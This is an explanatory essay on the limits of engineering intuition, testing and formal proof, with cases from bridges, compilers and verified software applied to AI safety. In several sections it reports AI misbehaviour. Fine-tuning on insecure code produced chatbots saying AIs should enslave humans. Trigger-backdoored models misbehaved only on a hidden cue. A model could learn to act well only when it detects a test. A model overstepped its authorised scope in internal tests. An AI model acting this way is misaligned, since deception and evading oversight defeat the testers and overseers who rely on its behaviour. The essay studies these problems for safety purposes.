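The institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress on three older benchmarks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the experts had done about as well overall as the superforecasters. Knowing the subject seems to have given the experts no advantage over people whose skill is forecasting.

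Other forecasts have been much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions for that year with the results on five benchmarks. The median forecast was about right on two and fairly close on two others. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, it was 20 percentage points too low. From the reasons some respondents gave, the writer guesses that they relied on a sense that the benchmark was hard instead of extending the existing trend. If so, extending the trend would have been more accurate than their intuition. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* likewise says that forecasters were about right on benchmarks in 2025, but expected too little revenue growth and too much public attention to AI.

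Benchmark scores are relatively easy to predict because they average over many tasks and usually rise. But scaling laws are often unreliable for specific abilities, and a good forecast of the average doesn't help engineers anticipate behaviour that nobody thought to measure.

### Bad code and worse opinions

In 2025, a group of AI safety researchers came across such behaviour after they gave normally working chatbots further training on examples of insecure computer code. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts that when a researcher asked one of these chatbots for three philosophical thoughts, it answered that AIs were superior to humans and should enslave them. One would expect the training only to make its code worse. Researchers call this unexpected effect *emergent misalignment*, and training on risky advice about extreme sports can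 also cause it.

The Decoder reported that the researchers had found the effect by chance and were surprised by it. They also trained models to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. These models behaved badly only when the trigger was present. A tester who did not know the trigger could have asked any number of ordinary questions and found nothing wrong.

Engineers had plenty of experience of giving chatbots extra training, but it had probably taught them little about how that training affects behaviour unrelated to the task. Someone who trains a model to write code will test the code and get prompt, plentiful feedback on it, but has no particular reason to ask for the model's opinions about humanity.

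Intuition from first principles doesn't settle whether narrow training will have broad effects. One can argue that the effects should be narrow because the examples concern only code, or that they should be broad because gradient descent can change any of the weights, and the model uses the same weights for code and for philosophy. The second argument is easy to find convincing now that the answer is known. An engineer who knows only the mechanism needs a calculation or an experiment to tell how strong each effect will be.

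### The technique that outlived its explanation

Engineers can also be right that a technique works but wrong about why. The best-known case in deep learning is batch normalisation, which Rahimi and Recht admired without understanding. Suppose a neuron's signals for four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Batch normalisation subtracts their average, 5, and divides by their standard deviation, about 2.24, which gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a change in an earlier layer doubles all four signals, the rescaled values stay the same.

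The inventors of batch normalization thought it worked because it reduced "internal covariate shift", so that each layer no longer had to adjust to inputs that kept changing. This became the standard explanation.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the expectation that batch normalisation helps training by making a network's signals more stable. They trained one image-recognition network without batch normalisation, one with it, and a third with batch normalisation followed by random noise, which moved and stretched the signals differently at every step. The noise was added deliberately to bring the instability back. The third network's signals were even less stable than the first's, but it still trained much better than the first and did almost as well as the second. When they added the same noise to the network without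 batch normalisation, it could not train at all.

Santurkar and colleagues then measured the shift in another way, by computing a layer's gradient before and after the program updated the earlier layers. If the updates disturbed the layer's task, the two gradients would differ. Batch normalisation often made the difference larger. In a simplified 25-layer network, it left the two gradients almost unrelated, although the network trained far better with it than without.

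Their own explanation is that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. They moved along the gradient and recorded how much it changed on the way. It changed much less with batch normalisation, especially early in training, when the difference was nearly a hundredfold. Training can take larger steps on a smoother loss without diverging, as it can on a parabola with less curvature. They also proved that batch normalisation smooths the loss under certain conditions.

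Santurkar and colleagues tried several other ways of rescaling the signals. These worked about as well, even though they made the signals shift more than in a network with no rescaling. An engineer who was looking for an alternative and trusted the old explanation would have rejected these methods because they didn't reduce the shift.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) accepts that the original explanation seems to be wrong, but defends the inventors because machine learning researchers publish thousands of similarly vague claims every year. Most of those claims have never been tested this way, so it is hard to know how many other popular techniques have wrong explanations.

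### The bridge that swayed

Older branches of engineering have the same problem. The Millennium Bridge, a footbridge across the Thames in London, opened in 2000. Its designers wanted it to look like a long blade, so they built a very shallow suspension bridge, which was light and unusually flexible from side to side. On opening day, the crowd made it sway sideways with a peak acceleration of about a fifth to a quarter of gravity.

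Engineers had long known that walkers can shake a bridge up and down. In 1831 a suspension bridge at Broughton in England collapsed under marching soldiers, and soldiers have broken step on bridges ever since. But a footstep pushes sideways only about a tenth as hard as it pushes down. Engineers assumed that the sideways pushes of people walking out of step would mostly cancel, so they paid little attention to these pushes.

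This first-principles intuition was reasonable but wrong, and evidence against it already existed. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) lists about 30 bridges that crowds have made sway sideways, including one in Germany that engineers described in 1972 and one in Japan that they described in 1993. But most engineers never meet such a case, so a designer could spend a whole career on footbridges without learning that the assumption was unsafe.

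To stop the bridge swaying, the engineering firm Arup ran controlled tests in which gradually more people, up to 275, walked across it. Any swinging object loses energy to friction and similar effects, which engineers call damping. Arup found that each walker, on average, added energy to the swaying, as if removing some of the bridge's damping. The firm fitted devices that absorb sideways motion, and these solved the problem.

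Meanwhile, another explanation became popular, which was that once the crowd was large enough, people began to step in time with the bridge and so with one another, and their combined pushes made it sway. The idea came from a well-developed mathematical theory of how clocks, cells and other oscillators synchronise, and the bridge became a standard example of that theory. Films of the opening day seemed to confirm the explanation, since they show dozens of people rocking from side to side together.

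Belykh and colleagues argue that this explanation reverses cause and effect. The films show heads and bodies moving together, which would happen anyway as people try to balance on a moving deck, but they don't show feet landing together. On the Japanese bridge, a video analysis found that at most 20 per cent of the crowd walked in time with the motion. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, instruments recorded a crowd causing two kinds of sideways swaying at once, neither of which matched the walking rhythm.

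They then showed how people who walk out of step can drive the sway. When one walker is on the left foot and another is on the right, the first pushes a steady deck to the left and the second pushes it equally hard to the right. If the deck moves slightly to the left, it carries both feet with it. The first walker's foot moves further out from the body, so that leg leans more and pushes harder to the left. The second walker's foot moves in under the body and pushes less to the right. The pushes no longer cancel, and the remaining force acts in the direction the deck is already moving.

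If the bridge's own damping is c₀, there are N walkers, and each adds an average amount σ, the total is

c₀ + Nσ.

Because σ is usually negative, the total damping reaches zero at N = −c₀/σ, and any larger crowd makes the swaying grow. ScienceAlert puts this threshold at about 165 people for the Millennium Bridge, so each person cancels about 1/165 of the original damping. With 160 people on the bridge, 3 per cent of the damping is left and small movements still die away, but with 170 they grow. An engineer who watched 160 people cross safely could easily conclude that ten more would make no difference.

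Belykh and colleagues simulated three kinds of walker: one that cannot fall into step, one that does so weakly and one that does so readily. In all three simulations, the bridge began to sway when the total damping dropped below zero. Walkers who fell into step did so after the swaying had begun. The account is still not a proof, because it depends on how people place their feet to keep their balance. Under one plausible rule for foot placement, the walkers would steady the bridge, but experiments give some support to a rule under which they make it sway.

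The extra damping worked while the theory was still in dispute because it drains energy from the swaying whether or not people walk in step. But designers of other bridges may need to know which theory is right. Belykh and colleagues find that a bridge that swings only 0.4 times a second can become unstable, and they call it potentially dangerous to rely on the popular explanation that the sway requires people to fall into step. Under that explanation, such a bridge would be safe because nobody walks that slowly, and its designers could save money by leaving out the dampers.

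Some experts also accepted that explanation. Igor Belykh had tried to apply the synchronisation theory to bridges, and he says in the University of Bristol's *The London Millennium Bridge wobble finally explained* that he changed his mind only after talking to colleagues at Bristol. Yet the physicist Brian Josephson had suggested something close to the new account four days after the bridge opened. He wrote that the problem had little to do with walking in step, and compared it to several people standing up in a small boat and rocking it as they try to keep their balance.

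### The predictions nobody remembers

Josephson's remark is impressive now because he turned out to be largely right. Other people presumably had equally confident ideas about the bridge that week, but nobody has had a reason to quote them since. Most stories about intuition are selected in the same way, including several told here. Kimi K2 became well known partly because its training went smoothly. Emergent misalignment became well known because it was a shock, and few people would have been interested if the training had produced the expected behaviour.

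Selective retelling can greatly distort people's impression of engineers. Suppose engineers make 1,000 predictions and 800 come true. If people retell one in ten of the failures but only one in a hundred of the successes, there will be 20 stories of failure and 8 of success, and engineers will seem to be wrong most of the time. A company that reports only its successful training runs creates the opposite impression. Cases like the bridge and batch normalisation illustrate how an expectation can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often expectations fail.

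To estimate a success rate, researchers need to choose the predictions, or at least the questions, before anyone knows which will make a good story. Zhao and colleagues finalized their main test sets before testing any forecaster on them. The Forecasting Research Institute recorded its experts' forecasts in advance. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment asked other AI safety researchers, before publishing, to rate how surprising various experimental results would be, which makes it harder for people to claim later that they had expected the results.

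But none of these studies examined engineers' predictions about the behaviour of systems they were building. Wen and colleagues' experts judged other people's ideas, Zhao and colleagues' forecasters were computer programs, and the institute's panel predicted the progress of the whole field. A company could collect this evidence with little effort by asking its engineers to write down, before each training run or release, what they expect and how likely they think it is. The record would also show whether they are right as often about a model's behaviour as about its loss.

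## What proofs and tests can each guarantee

A company that kept such a record would learn how far to trust its engineers, but their average success rate wouldn't settle whether a particular system is safe enough to release. Programmers had to make the same decision long before deep learning, and some expected that only proof would be good enough.

### Reliable programs that nobody had proved correct

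Tony Hoare (1996) observed in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* that large programs had become reliable although programmers had formally proved hardly any of them. In the 1970s it had been reasonable to predict that such programs would be too unreliable to use. Professional programmers left between one and ten errors in every thousand lines of code, and any of them could in principle bring down a whole system. Yet telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code and worked better than ever. Of several thousand deaths that a historian had reliably linked to dependence on computers, only about ten were due to software errors. Hoare had himself devised one of the main methods of proving programs correct, so he had no reason to play down the value of proof.

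He gave most of the credit to ordinary engineering. Experienced colleagues reviewed each design before work continued. The best teams planned their tests before anyone wrote code, and made them as severe as they could. When a test failed, they looked for the fault in their way of working as well as in the program. Programmers also over-engineered their systems. Some wrote extra programs that searched a system's tables for suspicious entries and reset them to safe values, which could raise the average time between crashes from hours to months.

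Fixing errors as they turned up also worked surprisingly well. Hoare compares software errors to two kinds of mosquito, one that bites at once and one that hardly ever bites. Customers use even a general-purpose program in much the same few ways, so they soon run into the errors that matter to them, and programmers fix those. A huge number of others may remain, but customers can still use the program quite happily. Suppose customers report 100 new errors a year, each so rare that it would come up about once in 5,000 years. The program must then contain about 500,000 such errors, and fixing every reported one for a thousand years would remove only a fifth of them.

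Hoare says the most reliable code came from teams that had survived ten years or more of testing and deadlines, and he credits their experience and intuition. He adds, "But don't stop the tests." These programmers had the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary, and they still needed their work checked.

Proof helped mostly in indirect ways. Programmers once wrote code that could jump from any line to any other, which made it hard to follow. Managers at IBM wanted them to stop, but needed to know that every task would still be possible. A theorem showed that it would, because any program with jumps has an equivalent without them. Research on proof also encouraged the use of types, which limit the values a variable may take. A computer can check these limits automatically, which gives programmers a small guarantee without having to write a proof.

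AI developers can copy much of this by reviewing one another's plans, testing severely and looking for the cause of each failure. But the harmless errors Hoare described stayed harmless because customers had no wish to find them, whereas many people search for prompts that make a chatbot misbehave. Repairs to a neural network are also less predictable than repairs to ordinary software. A programmer can correct one line and leave the rest alone, but engineers usually correct a network by training it further, which can change its behaviour widely, as the experiments with insecure code showed.

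### A compiler with a proof

A *compiler* translates the code people write into instructions that a processor can carry out. A mistake in the compiler can make a correct program give wrong answers. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues therefore built CompCert, a compiler for the language C, with a computer-checked proof that if CompCert succeeds in translating a program, the translation behaves as the original should. The proof covers any program that avoids operations that C leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero.

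Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers. Their program, Csmith, generates random but valid C programs. They translated each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 errors, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, mistranslated a comparison so that 1 came out as greater than 255.

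Csmith also found six mistranslations in CompCert, all in the compiler's first stage, which the proof did not cover. In one case, a program tested whether −1 was less than or equal to a number that could only be 0 or 1, and CompCert's translation evaluated the comparison as false.

Two more errors came from the processor description that the proof relied on. One type of instruction has room for a 16-bit number, which cannot be lower than −32,768, but CompCert put −44,432 there. The limit was missing from the description because CompCert's developers expected the next program in the chain to catch out-of-range numbers. That program did catch them, so the errors did no damage.

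Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time to search the verified core for mistranslations and found none, although they found errors in the corresponding part of every other compiler they tested. Partly because of their reports, Leroy later extended the proof to more of the first stage.

Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, tested newer versions of CompCert on two further sets of a million random programs each. He compared it with two popular compilers, GCC and Clang, with their optimisers, which speed up the translated code, switched off. GCC made one mistake in the first set, and none of the three made any in the second. The test results alone hardly distinguished the proven compiler from the other two. However, CompCert produced better code than GCC and Clang did without their optimisers, and Regehr expected those two to make a few mistakes per million programs with the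 optimisers on. The proof also gave users a reason to trust CompCert with programs that nobody had tried.

Regehr still wanted both kinds of evidence, since tests provide an independent check on whether the proof is about the right thing. Leroy agreed, and wrote in a reply that Csmith had found several cases where CompCert stopped with an internal error. These cases do not contradict the theorem, which covers only programs that CompCert translates, but a programmer who needed the translation would call them faults.

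### What the proofs had assumed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for errors of this sort in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with computer-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and must stay consistent even when messages are lost or a computer crashes. The rules they follow, called protocols, are notoriously hard to get right.

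Fonseca and colleagues searched the three systems for more than eight months and found 16 errors, none of them in the protocols. By contrast, users and developers had reported 12 protocol errors in one year in four well-known systems without proofs. Those four systems have far more users and features, so the numbers don't measure how much proof helped. But experienced programmers had struggled for decades to get these protocols right, and the proven versions appear to be correct.

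Eleven of the errors were in the layer of ordinary code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's code handled only user requests that arrived whole, so the server crashed when one arrived in pieces. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its code sent messages by a method that can lose or repeat them, so an old message that arrived a second time could overwrite newer data.

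Three more errors were in the tools that check or build the programs. One of IronFleet's tools could report that a program had passed when the proof checker had crashed. It would then have approved any program, even one with a supposed proof of a false statement.

The last two errors were in specifications, the statements of what a program is supposed to do. IronFleet's program ignored repeated requests, as most users would want. If a network fault causes a bank's computer to receive the same £100 deposit instruction twice, for example, the customer should still get only £100. But the specification did not require the program to ignore repeats, so it still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues removed the protection by changing seven lines. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and did not consider it an error, because they understood the relevant technical term differently.

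The faulty parts were usually only a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs assumed. An engineer might easily have thought them too simple to worry about.

With a proof, people have to trust a shorter list of assumptions instead of a large, complicated program. This is a great improvement if they can check the list, but they have to check it by reading, testing and judgement. A proof covers a model of the world and a specification. It doesn't show that the model matches the world or that the specification matches what people want.

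### A million clean tests

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out that tests can reveal the presence of errors but never their absence. They can, however, limit how common the errors are. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes N independent tests is

(1 − p)ᴺ.

Statisticians commonly ask for 95 per cent confidence, which here means ruling out any failure rate that would have given a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05. For a large N the solution is very close to

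p = 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A popular chatbot might answer a billion requests a day, and for such a system the formula gives these limits:

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures per day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but a million clean tests cannot show that. Whether 3,000 failures a day would matter depends on the kind of failure. Nobody would withdraw a chatbot for making 3,000 spelling mistakes a day, but giving out 3,000 sets of working weapon instructions would be a catastrophe.

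The count also starts again whenever engineers retrain the network, and the formula doesn't say how far the old results still apply.

### Three billion hours

Aircraft makers have struggled with this arithmetic for decades. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, spends about ten million hours in the air. If 100 different faults could each cause a crash, each fault must occur less than once in a billion hours to keep the expected number of such crashes over the fleet's lifetime to one at most. To show this with 95 per cent confidence for one fault by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one test machine or 3,400 years on a hundred running together.

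Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered two ways of avoiding so much testing. One was to extrapolate from the program's failure rate, which usually falls in a regular pattern as programmers fix errors one at a time. In one experiment, the rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.08 per cent after the sixth. On average, each repair after the first cut the rate to about a quarter of its previous value.

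An aircraft's control program may take in ten readings a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. To have less than one chance in a billion of failing during the flight, it must fail on fewer than three readings in 10¹⁵. If the trend in the experiment continued, programmers would reach that rate after fixing 23 errors. But the later errors show up so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program. The extrapolation also depends on the trend holding where nobody can check it, and engineers make a similar assumption when they extend a scaling law to a far larger model.

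The other approach was redundancy, in which three separate teams write the same program and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by collecting 27 versions of a program and running each on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers who work separately can still find the same parts of a problem difficult.

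Testing can easily miss a connection between the failures of different versions of a program. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true figure were once in ten million, engineers could test the system for a hundred years, most likely see no shared failure, and conclude that the versions were independent, even though shared failures were about a thousand times more frequent than they thought. AI developers make a similar assumption if they have one model check another's work, but two models that learned from much the same text may miss the same errors.

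*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also states that engineers can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability this way. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, questions whether the software itself needs to be that reliable. If a pilot or a backup system catches 99 failures out of 100, for example, the software can fail a hundred times as often without causing more accidents. But then someone has to show that the pilot or the backup does catch that many.

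### When tests do not resemble use

The 3/N formula assumes that the tests are a fair sample of how people will use the system. Software with a maintenance mode that staff almost never use could run perfectly in ordinary operation for twenty years and still fail on the first day someone switches that mode on.

Image classifiers have failed for less obvious reasons. Nguyen cites a well-known study in which they recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach, a flaw that a test set of farm photographs would not have revealed. Nguyen adds that nobody has a generally reliable way to tell when a new input is too unlike the training data for a network to handle, so engineers cannot reliably set aside the unusual cases and apply the formula to the rest. Models may also have seen the test questions during training, in which case a high score is weak evidence of how they will do on new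 ones.

The formula fails if a system behaves differently during testing. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Testers could have repeated the laboratory test a million times without seeing a car fail.

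Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed this behaviour into the cars. A neural network might learn something similar without anyone intending it, if training rewarded good behaviour in situations that look like tests. The developers would have to learn which signs the model responds to before they could design a test without them. Testers face the same problem with the chatbots that misbehaved only in response to a trigger. Running more tests shrinks the bound, but that doesn't help if the sample leaves out the cases that matter.

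### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof can cover cases that nobody has tested, so some researchers want to apply proofs to AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification or has only a small probability of failing to meet it.

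Suppose an AI controls the heater in a tank of water that must never exceed 90 °C. According to the world model, the water warms by at most 2 degrees a minute when the heater is on and doesn't warm when it is off. Once a minute the AI requests "on" or "off", and the verifier allows "on" only if the water is at 88 °C or below. From there the water can reach at most 90 °C within the minute. Above 88 °C, the heater stays off and the water gets no hotter. So water that starts below 90 °C will never go above it.

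This proof doesn't depend on how the AI works. The AI could be an enormous network that nobody understands, and it could even be trying to overheat the tank. The proposal can sometimes avoid the difficulty that has confined compact proofs to toy networks, because the verifier can check the AI's actions instead of its weights. It also fits Wilson's demand for proof of one limited property.

The proof depends on the thermometer being accurate. If the thermometer reads 3 degrees low, the verifier will allow heating when the water is at 91 °C, and the temperature can reach 93 °C. The specification covers only temperature, so if the AI also controlled the tap, it could flood the building without violating the specification. Fonseca and colleagues found the same weak points in verified software.

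Andrew Dickson raised objections of this kind in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs are about systems of symbols and apply to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. In his view, nobody can write a good enough description for the dangers that most worry people. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require an accurate model of the human body, and even a perfect model would be of little use without precise measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson also argues that developers cannot simply supply a guarantee with the software, because someone has to keep inspecting the equipment to check that the proof's assumptions are still true.

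Defenders of the proposal can answer part of this by making the model cautious. The model doesn't have to describe how the water circulates, as long as the tank never warms by more than 2 degrees a minute. If the thermometer may be wrong by up to 3 degrees, the verifier can lower its limit from 88 to 85 °C, and the proof works again. The system can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and shut down when they disagree. Engineers have long built safe structures by allowing for the worst load they expect, without knowing the exact load.

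This answer is convincing for tanks and perhaps for power stations, but much weaker for molecules. A cautious model would have to treat almost every untested molecule as possibly deadly, so the verifier would forbid them all. Chatbots are harder still, because their effects depend on what people do with the answers, and nobody has written a mathematical definition of "does not mislead the user". The proposal's value therefore depends on how many important uses of AI resemble the tank example.

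Most successes so far have been of that type. Nguyen's 2026 survey lists proofs that a small change to an input will not alter a network's answer, proofs that some machines controlled by networks are safe, and the use of proof-checking programs on what models write. But these methods either are still hard to apply to modern networks or work only where people can define precisely what counts as correct.

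### Cheaper proofs

Proofs of software have been rare partly because experts had to write them, often over years. AI systems may change this. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that the Lean program can check. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors.

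If a model can write proofs about software as readily as about mathematics, engineers could verify much more of each system. Fonseca and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 errors in their study were in connecting code that nobody had verified, and they recommend extending proofs to more of it. Doing so could prevent many such errors, provided that someone described the network and the disk accurately. Engineers would not have to trust the model, because a separate and much simpler program checks each step of the proof.

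Making proofs easier to produce would not have prevented the omission in IronFleet's specification. The proof was valid, and an AI could have produced another valid proof for the version without protection against repeated requests. Mathematicians have an advantage because many of their problems come with exact statements that people have studied for decades. Software users seldom know exactly what they want until they see a program do something they don't want.

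AI could make the gap between a specification and its intended meaning more dangerous. Nguyen cites Goodhart's law, that people and systems learn to exploit a measure once it becomes a target. If developers train a model to write programs that pass verification, training may favour programs that satisfy the specification in ways its writers did not foresee. People who wrote both the program and the specification usually knew what the specification was meant to say, so they would often have followed that intention even where the wording was incomplete.

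But AI could also help people find the gaps. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that damages a program at random and checks whether it still passes verification. The tool needed between 18 and about 8,000 attempts on average to rediscover the gap in IronFleet's specification, depending on the part of the program. A model that understood the code could probably find such gaps faster and suggest more revealing kinds of damage. Someone would still have to decide whether the damage matters in each program that passed, and experts can disagree about this, as IronFleet's developers and Fonseca's team did.

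### What developers relied on in 2026

Developers of the leading models have no such proofs about how their models will behave, so they base their decisions on other evidence. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

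OpenAI's decision relied on tests to show that a fault exists, which is what tests do best. A single real failure is enough to show this, and frequent failures in a small number of tests show that the fault is common. OpenAI could see that the model overstepped its limits without a theory of why it did. Passing every test doesn't rule out rare failures, so if the tests had found nothing, the decision would have been much harder, because the company would have had to judge whether the tests were good enough to find a fault.

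The same month, OpenAI called for developers to produce *safety cases* before they continue training the most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writers divide the main claim into smaller claims and give evidence for each, so that a reviewer can see what the conclusion depends on. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have used safety cases for decades.

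A safety case can combine every kind of evidence engineers have. For the water tank, a proof would show that the verifier's rule keeps the temperature below 90 °C if the model is right. Measurements would support the claim that the heater cannot warm the water faster than 2 degrees a minute, and regular inspections would check the thermometer. The writers would also have to claim that they had thought of every important way the tank could become dangerous. They would rely largely on working knowledge for this claim, because no proof or test can cover a hazard that nobody has included.

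A safety case is harder to make for a training run than for a finished product, because the model doesn't exist yet. Developers can test earlier and smaller models, but then have to argue that the results will carry over to a larger model with different training data. Nobody has a rule for predicting whether they will, so part of the argument would have to rest on the developers' expectations about the new model.
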